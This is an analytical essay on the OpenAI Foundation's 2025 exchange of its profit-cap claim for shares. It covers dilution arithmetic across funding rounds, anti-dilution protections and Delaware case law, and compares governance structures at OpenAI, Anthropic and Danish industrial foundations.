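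There is some evidence that the nonprofit had a smaller claim on future profits. In a tax filing before the exchange, it reported no "controlled entities". Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Transformer that this probably meant the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of future profits. Half of the company's 2024 valuation of $157 billion was $78.5 billion, but that figure is a poor guide to what the nonprofit would have received from a windfall. If capped investors were entitled to the first $272 billion, a company worth $157 billion would have had nothing left for the nonprofit, however much the nonprofit stood to receive later.

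OpenAI's main defence was that ordinary shares attract capital, and that it might need hundreds of billions of dollars or even trillions. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argued this as the company's expert witness at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026), he would rather have 30% of a $200 billion company than a much larger share of a much smaller one.

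Coates's argument is reasonable for an ordinary success but weak for a windfall, because the more OpenAI would have been worth with the caps, the more it must grow for the 26% stake to match the old claim. If it would have been worth $500 billion, on Levine's estimate, it has to reach $877 billion, which easier fundraising might achieve. If it would have been worth $10 trillion, with $1 trillion of capped claims, it has to reach $34.6 trillion.

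Mowshowitz also pointed out that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors while the earlier ones kept their caps. Removing the caps on money already invested raises no new money. OpenAI did face threats that investors would demand their money back, and they could reportedly claw back $26.6 billion, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Mowshowitz doubted that people who had invested at valuations below $200 billion would ask for a refund from a company worth $500 billion. He is probably right about them, but Microsoft was in a stronger position. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that Microsoft could veto any change to its profit rights. OpenAI may have had to offer it something to get a simpler structure, though that doesn't explain why the nonprofit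 should have borne so much of the cost.

Taylor gave a different justification, saying the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Early money could fund work on AI's risks while that work can still make a difference. The nonprofit could have received money from its old claim only after the investors had received their full returns, which might have been too late.

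The attorneys general accepted the terms, but that is limited evidence that the price was fair. Delaware's Kathy Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and aimed to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly in financial terms. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives no figure for what the nonprofit surrendered. In the agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025), the state relied "expressly and solely" on information and assurances from OpenAI, including an assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. OpenAI's board, which had its own independent financial advisers, approved the terms unanimously.

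The trial did not settle the price either, because Musk was suing over the use of his own donations. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. Not For Private Gain took the most careful position on the price. It would welcome the outcome if the shares and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had before. It thought this unlikely, but could not do the calculation without knowing the caps and the warrant's full terms. The evidence favours the critics if a windfall is a serious possibility, as OpenAI maintained when it designed the cap.

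### How long the promise lasted

The nonprofit's own board agreed to give up the cap. OpenAI never refused a payment, and no court found the cap unenforceable. The legal remedies for a broken windfall clause would have been of little use because they require a distributor that wants to sue, and here the nonprofit entitled to the money also controlled the company that wanted to be free of the obligation.

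OpenAI dropped its profit cap while it was still short of capital, whereas the usual worry is that a firm will refuse to share once it is rich. The promise had cost almost nothing in 2019, but it became expensive years before any payment was due, once the windfall looked plausible enough for investors to want it themselves. Future signatories of a windfall clause would come under the same pressure from investors.

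Microsoft, which had a veto and its own shareholders to answer to, fared very differently when it exchanged its capped rights for 27% of the company. That stake was worth about $135 billion at the time, more than the $92 billion Microsoft had aimed for in 2023, and its value has no upper limit. Microsoft and the nonprofit both held contractual claims on the same profits, and Microsoft, the only one with a commercial reason to bargain hard, received the larger shareholding.

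The promise still had some value. It belonged to a charity, so OpenAI could not simply cancel it, and it had to satisfy two attorneys general before the exchange could go ahead. A pledge to the public, with no charity to own it, would have had less protection. The nonprofit's board could agree to another bad exchange, but outsiders can check the price of shares, while they could never check the value of profits above undisclosed caps.

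### The Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a December 2026 New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the exchange. On December 31, 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares. The total of about $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

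If the equity was still 26% of the company, the filing implies the company was worth about $539 billion. The share rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the Foundation valued the warrant at about as much as another 5% of the company. This valuation is useful because OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant might bring.

A year earlier, the OpenAI Foundation's tax return had shown net assets of just $14 million. The right to all profits above the caps therefore added little or nothing to that figure, although critics would soon value the right at hundreds of billions of dollars. Accounts often leave out uncertain future income, so the low figure doesn't prove the right was worthless. But the nonprofit could hardly have sold part of the right or borrowed against it to fund its work, and shares make both much easier.

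## How a shareholding shrinks as a company raises money

The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, but that percentage shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to others. Advanced AI is expensive to build, so a foundation that receives shares years before a windfall may own much less of the company when the windfall arrives.

### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

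Take a company with one billion shares priced at $400 each, which makes it worth $400 billion. It sells 250 million new shares at the same price and raises $100 billion. Its post-money valuation, the value just after the round including the new money, is $500 billion. The new investors own 250 million of 1.25 billion shares, or 20%, which is also the new money divided by the post-money valuation. Call this fraction *f*. A holder who buys nothing keeps 1 − *f* of its old percentage, so a foundation with 5% falls to 4%. After *n* rounds, a stake that began at *s* has become:

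*s* × (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)

The order of the funding rounds does not affect the final stake. Five rounds that each dilute existing shareholders by 10% reduce a stake by 41%, not 50%, because each round after the first dilutes a smaller holding.

A lower percentage need not mean a loss. The foundation had 5% of $400 billion and now has 4% of $500 billion. Both are worth $20 billion, because the company now holds the $100 billion it raised. If the new shares sell at a fair price, the round itself doesn't change the value of existing stakes. According to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI over nine months, mostly a "dilution gain" from the 2025 restructuring. Accountants use that term when a holder's percentage falls but the company's value rises by more than enough to make up for it.

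### The Foundation's stake in 2026

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a round of $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which makes *f* 14.3%. If the Foundation bought nothing and had no special protection, its stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, while the value of its shares rose from $130 billion to about $190 billion. The whole increase came from a higher valuation of the existing business, which investors put at $730 billion before adding their money.

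OpenAI raised money again in November. Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the first $11 billion had arrived, that the total might reach $20 billion, and that the $1.25 trillion valuation excluded the new money. Five days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that put the amount raised at $15 billion. The table applies the formula to both rounds and to five hypothetical ones.

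| Event | *f* | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of October 2025 | – | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026: $122 billion raised | 14.3% | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026: $15 billion raised | 1.2% | 22.0% | $278 billion |
| Five further rounds | 10% each | 13.0% | More than $278 billion if the company is worth over $2.1 trillion |

The November round diluted existing shareholders so little because it was small and the price was high. At November's price, even the $122 billion raised in March would have taken only 8.9% of the company. A somewhat lower price also makes little difference in a small round. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) had reported a higher target valuation, though OpenAI's finance chief said that figure began with a media report. On a $20 billion round, the lower valuation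 increases *f* from 1.4% to 1.6%.

Much larger rounds may follow. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report that OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres. If it raised all of that by selling shares at November's price, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 14%. Revenue and loans will presumably cover part of this spending, but a stake of 13% is a realistic possibility. At a company value of $10 trillion, that stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, half the value of an undiluted 26% stake.

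The Foundation's actual percentage is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI issues the shares for that $35 billion only when Amazon pays, the March round left the Foundation with 23.2% for now.

*The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), an anonymous ownership table, lists the Foundation at 25.8% in both October 2025 and April 2026, and still lists Microsoft at almost 27%. Its percentages for Amazon and Nvidia are their investments divided by $852 billion. If all these figures were right, employees and the remaining investors would have absorbed the entire dilution, and their combined share would have fallen from 47% to about 33%. The table more likely mixes holdings from before and after the round. Microsoft's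 own filing gives about 27% on March 31, the day the round closed, but may not count the new shares either. Microsoft would have had to buy about $33 billion in shares to keep that percentage, but its total commitment to OpenAI is $13 billion, according to om.co.

In September the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. At March's valuation that is a little over 23% of the company, which fits the formula better than the anonymous table does. An official figure may not come until OpenAI's public offering. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had submitted its registration document confidentially. The public version must list every holder of more than 5%, but Deutscher doesn't expect the offering until 2027. In December 2026, the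 New York Times report quoted by Slashdot still used the 26% figure from October 2025.

### When a round takes value too

A foundation loses money when the company sells new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose the existing business is really worth *V*, but investors buy in at a valuation of *P* before the new money. The loss to a holder with a stake of *s* is:

*s* × *f* × (*V* − *P*)

If OpenAI had really been worth $1 trillion before the March round, rather than $730 billion, the Foundation would have lost 26% × 14.3% × $270 billion, or about $10 billion. The value of its shares would still have risen since October, so a rising share price doesn't prove that a round was fair.

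A foundation that exists to share an AI windfall may think even the market price is too low. In the previous section's example, investors value a company at $500 billion because they see a 4% chance that it will be worth $10 trillion and expect it to be worth $104 billion otherwise. A foundation that puts the chance at 10% thinks the company is worth about $1.09 trillion. If the company sells $50 billion of new shares at the investors' price, a foundation that owns 26% loses $14 billion by its own estimate. It might still support the sale, because the company may never reach the windfall without the money. But it has good reason to prefer loans, or fewer and later share sales, whenever those would meet the company's needs.

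Giving shares away is the extreme case of underpricing them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't explained whether the 5% it might give the US government under Altman's proposal would be new shares or existing ones, perhaps the Foundation's. At November's valuation, issuing new shares would cost the Foundation about $14 billion, since all shareholders would share the loss. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5% from its own shares, it would bear the entire loss of about $63 billion.

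Employee grants are harder to judge because the company receives work in return. If the grants replace an equal amount of cash pay, shareholders are no worse off. Shareholders lose value when the grants exceed what the company needs to recruit and keep its staff. Grants also come every year, including years without a funding round. A company that gives staff new shares equal to 3% of the enlarged total each year will reduce each existing stake by 26% over a decade. Combined with the five imaginary rounds, that would reduce the Foundation's stake from 22% to below 10%.

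Investors can also take value through the terms of their shares. If a company is sold or wound up, investors with a liquidation preference get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the March investors had this right (OpenAI has not published the terms), and a buyer later paid $300 billion for the company. The March investors would take their $122 billion first, leaving $178 billion for the other shareholders. The Foundation would get $46 billion of that, instead of the $67 billion its 22.3% stake would bring without the preference.

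This kind of preference does no harm in a windfall, because investors then do better by converting to ordinary shares and taking their percentage. It usually disappears when a company goes public. Some investors negotiate harsher terms that return a multiple of their investment, or that let them collect the preference and then share in the rest. These terms matter to a foundation mainly if it needs its shares to keep some value when the company does poorly.

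### Protections and who pays for them

The simplest protection is a right to buy into each new round, known as a pre-emptive or pro rata right. A holder with 26% may buy 26% of the new shares, at the same price as other investors, to keep its percentage. In March that would have cost the Foundation $31.7 billion, when it planned to spend at least $1 billion on its charitable work over the following year. A charity whose wealth is almost entirely in the company's shares can't raise that much without selling some of them, and selling old shares to buy new ones at the same price wouldn't increase its holding. Borrowing would work, but it would make the charity a leveraged investor in a single risky company.

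A foundation without cash could still benefit from the right if the contract allowed it to sell the right to someone else. When the new shares are fairly priced, nobody would pay for the right, but the foundation isn't losing any value. When they are too cheap, an investor should be willing to pay up to *s* × *f* × (*V* − *P*), which is exactly what the foundation loses from the underpricing. In the example of the $1 trillion company, the Foundation could have sold its right for up to $10 billion. The foundation's percentage would still fall. Companies may dislike the arrangement because they want to choose their shareholders, though they could limit sales to a list of approved buyers. A buyer would also need enough information about the company to see that the shares were cheap.

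Venture capital investors usually rely on price adjustments instead. They hold preferred shares, which they can convert into ordinary shares. The number of ordinary shares they receive for each preferred share is its original price divided by a conversion price. The two prices start equal, so each preferred share initially converts into one ordinary share. If the company later sells shares at a lower price, the conversion price falls and each preferred share converts into more ordinary shares.

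Under a full ratchet, the conversion price drops all the way to the new price. A weighted-average adjustment takes account of how many cheap shares the company sold:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (*A* + *B*) ÷ (*A* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of shares before the round, *B* is the number that the new investors would have received for their money at the old conversion price, and *C* is the number they actually received. Suppose the company with one billion shares at $400 runs into trouble and sells 200 million shares at $200, raising $40 billion. At the old price, investors would have received 100 million shares for that money. A foundation that held 50 million preferred shares, and so owned 5% before the sale, would end up as follows.

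| Protection | Conversion price | Foundation's ordinary shares | Percentage after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | 50 million | 4.2% |
| Weighted average | $367 | 54.5 million | 4.5% |
| Full ratchet | $200 | 100 million | 8.0% |

The full ratchet raises the foundation's percentage at everyone else's expense. In its simplest form, selling a single share at $200 would lower the conversion price as much as the whole round would. It can also deter the investors a struggling company needs. If the foundation had 26% of this company, a full ratchet would double its 260 million shares, and the new investors would get 13.7% for their $40 billion instead of the 16.7% they expected. They would therefore offer less per share, which would lower the conversion price again. Weighted-average terms are much more common for this reason.

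Neither adjustment would have helped the Foundation in 2026, because OpenAI's share price rose in both rounds. The adjustments protect a holder against a falling price, but a successful AI company is more likely to dilute its foundation through many share sales at rising prices. A foundation that received its shares as a gift would also have to negotiate the starting price for an adjustment, since it paid nothing for them.

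Only a fixed percentage would deal with that kind of dilution. Each time the company sold shares, it would give the foundation enough free ones to restore its stake. Restoring a stake of *s* takes *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) free shares for every share sold, or 35 for every 100 if the stake is 26%. In the March round, this would have made the Foundation's holding worth $221.5 billion instead of $189.8 billion. The $31.7 billion difference is again the amount the Foundation would have needed to buy its part of the round under a pre-emptive right, but with a fixed percentage the other shareholders would in effect pay it.

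Investors have reason to resist, because 26 cents of every dollar invested would go to the Foundation. If the March investors had insisted on their full 14.3%, everyone else would have lost 19.4% of their holdings instead of 14.3%. New investors might demand a lower price to make up for the free shares the company would have to issue in future rounds, and the company might put off raising money it could use well. The cost also recurs for as long as the company sells shares. Limiting how long the protection lasts makes the idea more acceptable. American universities that license inventions to young companies sometimes take a stake that can't shrink until the company has raised an agreed sum. But a limit low enough for investors to accept would probably be reached long before an AI developer had finished raising money.

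The Foundation is not known to have any of these protections. Not For Private Gain's list of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general includes a Foundation veto over issuing new shares that can vote for directors, or more of the special class of shares that lets the Foundation appoint them. This veto preserves the Foundation's control while its financial percentage falls, but nothing on the list restricts ordinary share sales. The warrant might bring the Foundation more shares in a windfall, but that depends on the share price, not on how much its stake has been diluted. OpenAI's private contracts may contain other terms.

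### Suing over an unfair share sale

Without a contractual right, a diluted holder has to rely on company law, which in OpenAI's case means Delaware's. Delaware shareholders have no right to buy into new rounds unless the company's charter or a contract grants one. Courts rarely second-guess the price of new shares if the directors who set it have no personal interest in the sale. They are stricter when a controlling shareholder buys the shares, and may require proof that both the price and the bargaining were fair. Since amendments in 2025, unless the deal takes the company private, it can generally avoid that test with the informed approval of either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes of disinterested shareholders.

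The leading case on who may sue is *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2021. Brookfield owned 51% of TerraForm Power, a renewable energy company. In 2018 it bought $650 million of new shares at $10.66 each, which raised its holding to about 65%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the price was too low. During the case, Brookfield's affiliates bought the rest of TerraForm, so the plaintiffs were no longer shareholders.

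Their case then depended on whether the claim belonged to them or to TerraForm. An earlier decision, *Gentile v. Rossette* (2006), had allowed minority shareholders to sue for themselves when a controller increased its stake by buying shares too cheaply. The court overruled *Gentile*, reasoning that the company had suffered the injury by receiving too little for its shares, and that the minority's loss followed from the company's. Such a claim is derivative, meaning that shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholders who sue must also keep their shares throughout the case, so Rosson and the others could not continue.

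The court's reasoning makes financial sense for a holder that keeps its shares. In the example of the $1 trillion company, the March investors should have paid another $45 billion for their 14.3%. If a court made them pay it to the company, the Foundation's 22.3% would gain $10 billion, exactly what it had lost. However, the payment would not restore the Foundation's percentage, and it would be hard to win. A shareholder must usually ask the directors to bring the case, or convince the court that asking would be pointless. A takeover can end the case before anyone decides whether the investors' price was fair. The former shareholders can then argue only that the takeover price should have included the value of the lost claim.

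The OpenAI Foundation owns a minority of the company's shares but appoints the directors who set the price of new ones. It could remove directors who sold shares too cheaply, which is faster than suing them. But almost the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's, so they would have to object to their own decision. Dilution on bad terms could therefore go unchallenged, even though the Foundation has more power than most minority shareholders.

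*Rosson* does not affect contractual claims. A holder whose contract promises protection against dilution can sue in its own name and keep the damages, even after a takeover. A foundation negotiating a transfer should therefore put its protection in the contract. The most it can expect investors to accept is probably a right to buy shares in new rounds, with permission to sell that right to others. Unlike a guaranteed fixed percentage, this right costs investors nothing when the new shares are fairly priced.

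## Separating votes from the right to profits

A company can separate its shareholders' votes from their right to payouts (their economic rights) by creating different classes of shares in its charter. A foundation whose share of the profits has fallen to 13% can still control the company if its votes come from a special class of shares that new shares don't dilute.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Investors buy Class A, which has full economic rights and one vote per share. Class N has the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one, and its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry votes but no economic rights. A trust holds the single Class T share, a company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class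 F share, and employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. OpenAI also has a Class N, but the OpenAI Foundation uses it to control the board.

| What the holder has | What it can stop | What it can collect | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money without votes (Anthropic's Class N) | Little except changes to the rights of its own class | The same amount per share as voting shareholders | Directors who declare dividends, or a buyer for its shares |
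| Votes without money (Anthropic's Class T) | Whatever the directors it appoints are willing to block | Nothing | Directors who share its aims |
| Both (the OpenAI Foundation) | The same, plus anything on an agreed list of vetoes | Its percentage of dividends and of any sale price | Directors who share its aims, and investors willing to buy into a company it controls |

### Money without votes

Shareholders can't normally demand a dividend, because the directors decide whether to pay one. Suppose a foundation owns 5% of a company that earns $500 billion in a year, and the directors pay out a fifth of it. The foundation collects $5 billion instead of the $25 billion it would get from a full payout. The other $400 billion stays in the company and should raise the share price if the directors spend it well, so the foundation can sell some shares to make up the difference. A shareholder without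 votes can only sue or sell if the directors spend the money badly.

According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic has put 846.8 million nonvoting Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic reportedly sought. They become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer takes them, so the lack of votes should hardly reduce their price. Whether this counts as a present transfer depends on who controls the fund, because the shares have not really left the company if Anthropic can still direct it.

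Equal treatment gives non-voting shareholders some protection, since the people in control can't pay themselves a dividend without paying everyone else. That protection weakens when the people in control own little of the company. Anthropic's seven founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 10% of the company. If they give away 80%, as they have pledged, they will keep about 2% of the company and receive about two cents of every dollar of dividends. Their Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the general vote. Founders who keep their pledges will therefore have less financial reason to care about dividends, including those for the charities that received their shares.

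### OpenAI's Class N stock

For as long as the OpenAI Foundation holds Class N stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware News (2025) lists the same powers among Delaware's conditions. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
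- change the part of its charter that states its mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create new shares that vote for directors, with an exception for a class called Class B
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder more than other shareholders

The veto over sales matters most for sharing a windfall, because moving the AI business to another company is the easiest way to make a promise to share it worthless. The list does not cover dividends, borrowing or employee share grants. If the Foundation wants a dividend, it has to appoint directors who will declare one, and those directors must also consider the other shareholders. Safety and security are the only matters on which the charter requires directors to consider the mission alone.

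Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but, as Not For Private Gain explains, no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so the other shareholders couldn't appoint directors of their own.

The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote harder to win. If the Foundation owns a fraction *s* of the votes and opposes the removal, its opponents need a fraction (2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*) of all other votes. The table assumes that every ordinary share has one vote and that unvoted shares count against removal.

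| Foundation's percentage | Other shareholders who must agree |
|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 90% |
| 22% (estimate for November 2026) | 85% |
| 13% (after five further rounds) | 77% |
| 0% (if it sold everything) | 67% |

If Microsoft bought no new shares in 2026, its stake has fallen from 27% to about 23%. The shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation then hold about 55%, too little to remove directors on their own. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares to other investors, the shareholders other than Microsoft would hold about 77% and could remove directors without Microsoft's help.

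Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still control the board. Selling might be sensible for the beneficiaries, because it would turn a risky holding in one company into a diversified fund. But it would also end their claim on an AI windfall and leave the company controlled by a foundation that would lose nothing financially if the company failed.

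The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a charter amendment that materially reduces its Class N rights. Surrendering the stock isn't on that list, though it would arguably count as a change of control.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these rights will survive a public offering unchanged. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no amendments to the charter since the restructuring and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would outlast the offering. Under the memorandum, the rights depend on the Foundation holding the stock and have no end date, so they should continue unless the Foundation agrees to change them. An offering could even strengthen the Foundation's position, because a two-thirds majority of all shares is harder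 to assemble from thousands of small investors, many of whom never vote, than from a few large ones.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave control over most of its board to people with no financial stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five independent trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust holds a Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust receives no dividends and would get nothing from a sale. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, including one held by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that the founders helped select the first ones.

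The public offering in November left the Trust's majority in place but changed who chooses the other three directors. Previously, holders of common shares elected two and investors with preferred shares elected one. The founders now control all three seats through Class F shares. New share issues can't dilute this class, but it disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes follow the public's.

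Removing the Trust's power looks difficult. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter just before the offering, found that converting Class T into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The original 2023 terms also included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic did not disclose the required percentages then, and the trust agreement was still private when loops wrote. If the failsafe remains and counts Class F votes, only a group that includes the founders could use it, because outside investors together have at most 49.9% of the votes.

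The company and some long-standing large shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the public cannot. A second private contract, the voting agreement, may also limit whom the trustees can appoint. The power to appoint directors also has little effect unless the trustees use it. As of early October, the Trust had left one of its four seats empty since May, so it had appointed only three of the six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

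The Trust's main limitation as a way to share wealth is that it has none of its own. It could appoint directors who favour large donations, and directors of a public benefit corporation have room to approve some. But they would have to balance those donations against shareholders' interests, and nobody could sue the Trust for failing to secure donations. The Trust is better suited to overseeing the company's conduct than to distributing a windfall to the public.

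### The Danish foundations

Denmark has much longer experience of foundations that hold both votes and a financial stake in a company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's capital and controls about 77% of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation has a similar share of the votes in the brewer Carlsberg, with about 30% of the capital. Scholars call these industrial foundations. They usually aim to keep the company going and to give money to good causes.

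Both companies have one class of shares with ten times as many votes as the other. If a foundation owns all the high-vote shares, and these make up a fraction *a* of the capital, its share of the votes is:

10*a* ÷ (1 + 9*a*)

At Novo Nordisk, *a* is about 24%, which gives the foundation 76% of the votes. The foundation also gets some votes from ordinary shares. It would keep a majority until *a* fell to one-eleventh, or 9.1%, so Novo Nordisk could more than double its number of shares before the foundation lost control.

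Carlsberg used this flexibility to pay for an acquisition. Its foundation's rules had required the foundation to hold more than half of the capital, which limited how many shares the brewer could sell. In 2007 the foundation lowered that minimum to a quarter while keeping a majority of the votes. The following year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner to help buy part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation accepted a smaller percentage of the profits in exchange for control of a larger company.

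Economists expected such companies to perform badly, because nobody in charge gets rich when the company does well. The evidence mostly contradicts them. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as other listed companies there. *Performance and Policy of Foundation-Owned Firms in Germany* (Herrmann and Franke, 2002) reached a similar result for Germany. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish company data and found that foundation-owned firms borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, against 10% for other firms.

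Selection probably explains much of a gap that large, because founders tend to leave a company to a foundation once it has succeeded. Suppose a quarter of all new companies last 20 years and a tenth last 40. A company that has reached its twentieth year then has a 40% chance of reaching its fortieth. If founders transferred only 20-year-old companies, 40% of foundation-owned companies would reach their fortieth year, compared with 10% of all new companies, even if foundation ownership made no difference. Survival also partly reflects the foundations' refusal to sell, since a company that accepts a good takeover offer disappears from the data just as a bankrupt one does.

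Hansmann and Thomsen avoided some of these problems in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. Among 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, they found better performance where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. This is a bad sign for OpenAI, where almost the same people sit on the foundation's and the company's boards. But the correlation may not be causal, because a well-run company may also find it easier to keep the two apart.

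The Danish record shows that a foundation can control a large, profitable company for decades without ruining it. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because brewers and drug makers can pay for most of their growth from profits, and cautious borrowing suits them. A foundation that financed an AI company the same way might leave it short of money to compete with its rivals.

### How well control protects the money

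Control is most useful against a takeover. In the first section's takeover example, the foundation received $100 billion for a stake that would later have been worth $500 billion. With OpenAI's list of vetoes, the foundation could have blocked the sale and ended up $400 billion better off. But if the developer had then lost the race and its shares had become worthless, blocking the sale would have cost the foundation nearly $100 billion, so the veto's value depends on the judgement of the people who use it.

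Voting control works more slowly against poor management. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and October 2025, when its foundation demanded a new board. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. A non-voting shareholder could only have sold its shares or waited. But the foundation's votes did not prevent the loss, and replacing the board can't reverse it unless the new directors do better.

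Legal control also depends on people who are free to leave. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority over the company when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The nonprofit's authority also did not protect its claim on profits above the caps, which its own board traded away two years later. In both cases the board had the votes it needed but lacked a way to use them without damaging the company, or enough people who wanted to use them.

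Owning shares can also change how a holder votes. If delaying a new model lowered a company's value by $10 billion, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion through its 22% stake, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain raises the same concern about the Foundation's warrant, because a payoff tied to a much higher share price may reward speed when the public would be better off with caution. Despite this incentive, the Foundation's safety committee has formally requested two delays. The stake gives the Foundation a reason to protect its beneficiaries' wealth, but it also makes the Foundation a less impartial judge of the company's risks.

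### What control costs

Critics of these arrangements argue that investors pay less for shares in a company whose controller may put something else ahead of profit. If so, a foundation that insists on control lowers the value of its own stake. Bracy warned that OpenAI's governance could harm shareholders and urged the US securities regulator to pause the offering or attach conditions until the company disclosed the risks. Before Anthropic's filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 afterward. The range extended much further below the current score than above it, partly because nobody yet knew what would happen to the Trust.

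Investors have so far bought the shares anyway, including in both of OpenAI's 2026 funding rounds, when the Foundation already had its powers. Novo Nordisk was for a while the most valuable company in Europe. Unequal votes have also become common in the United States, where 41% of the companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

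Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with two classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't settle whether separating votes from profits hurts investors. The returns start from the price after the offering, so if investors had paid less for the shares because they disliked the voting terms, that discount would have raised later returns. Founders of the most promising companies can also insist on keeping control, so the voting terms may be a result of success. And these founders usually owned a lot of stock, unlike a trust with no money at stake.

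The size of the discount is therefore unknown, but its effect on a foundation is easy to calculate. Suppose Class N makes OpenAI worth 10% less than it otherwise would be. At November's valuation of about $1.27 trillion, the loss is roughly $140 billion. The Foundation bears $31 billion of it through its 22% stake, and the other shareholders bear about $110 billion. Those shareholders could offer the Foundation $60 billion to surrender its Class N stock, and both sides would expect to end up richer. A board that thought of the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker would find that offer hard to refuse, just as its predecessor found it hard to refuse investors who wanted the profit cap removed.

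## Capture by insiders and the oversight of charities

The OpenAI Foundation's directors would decide whether to refuse such an offer, and nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. Directors in that position can use a charity for their own or the company's ends without stealing anything. The charity can keep all its shares while somebody else gets much of the benefit.

### How a charity loses value without losing its shares

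Insiders can divert wealth from a charity through a contract with a business that a director partly owns. Suppose a developer pays a supplier $1 billion more than its chips are worth, and one of the developer's directors owns 10% of the supplier. The director gains $100 million. A foundation that owns 22% of the developer loses $220 million, even though it still has the same number of shares. The temptation is strongest for directors who own little of the developer, because they bear almost none of the loss.

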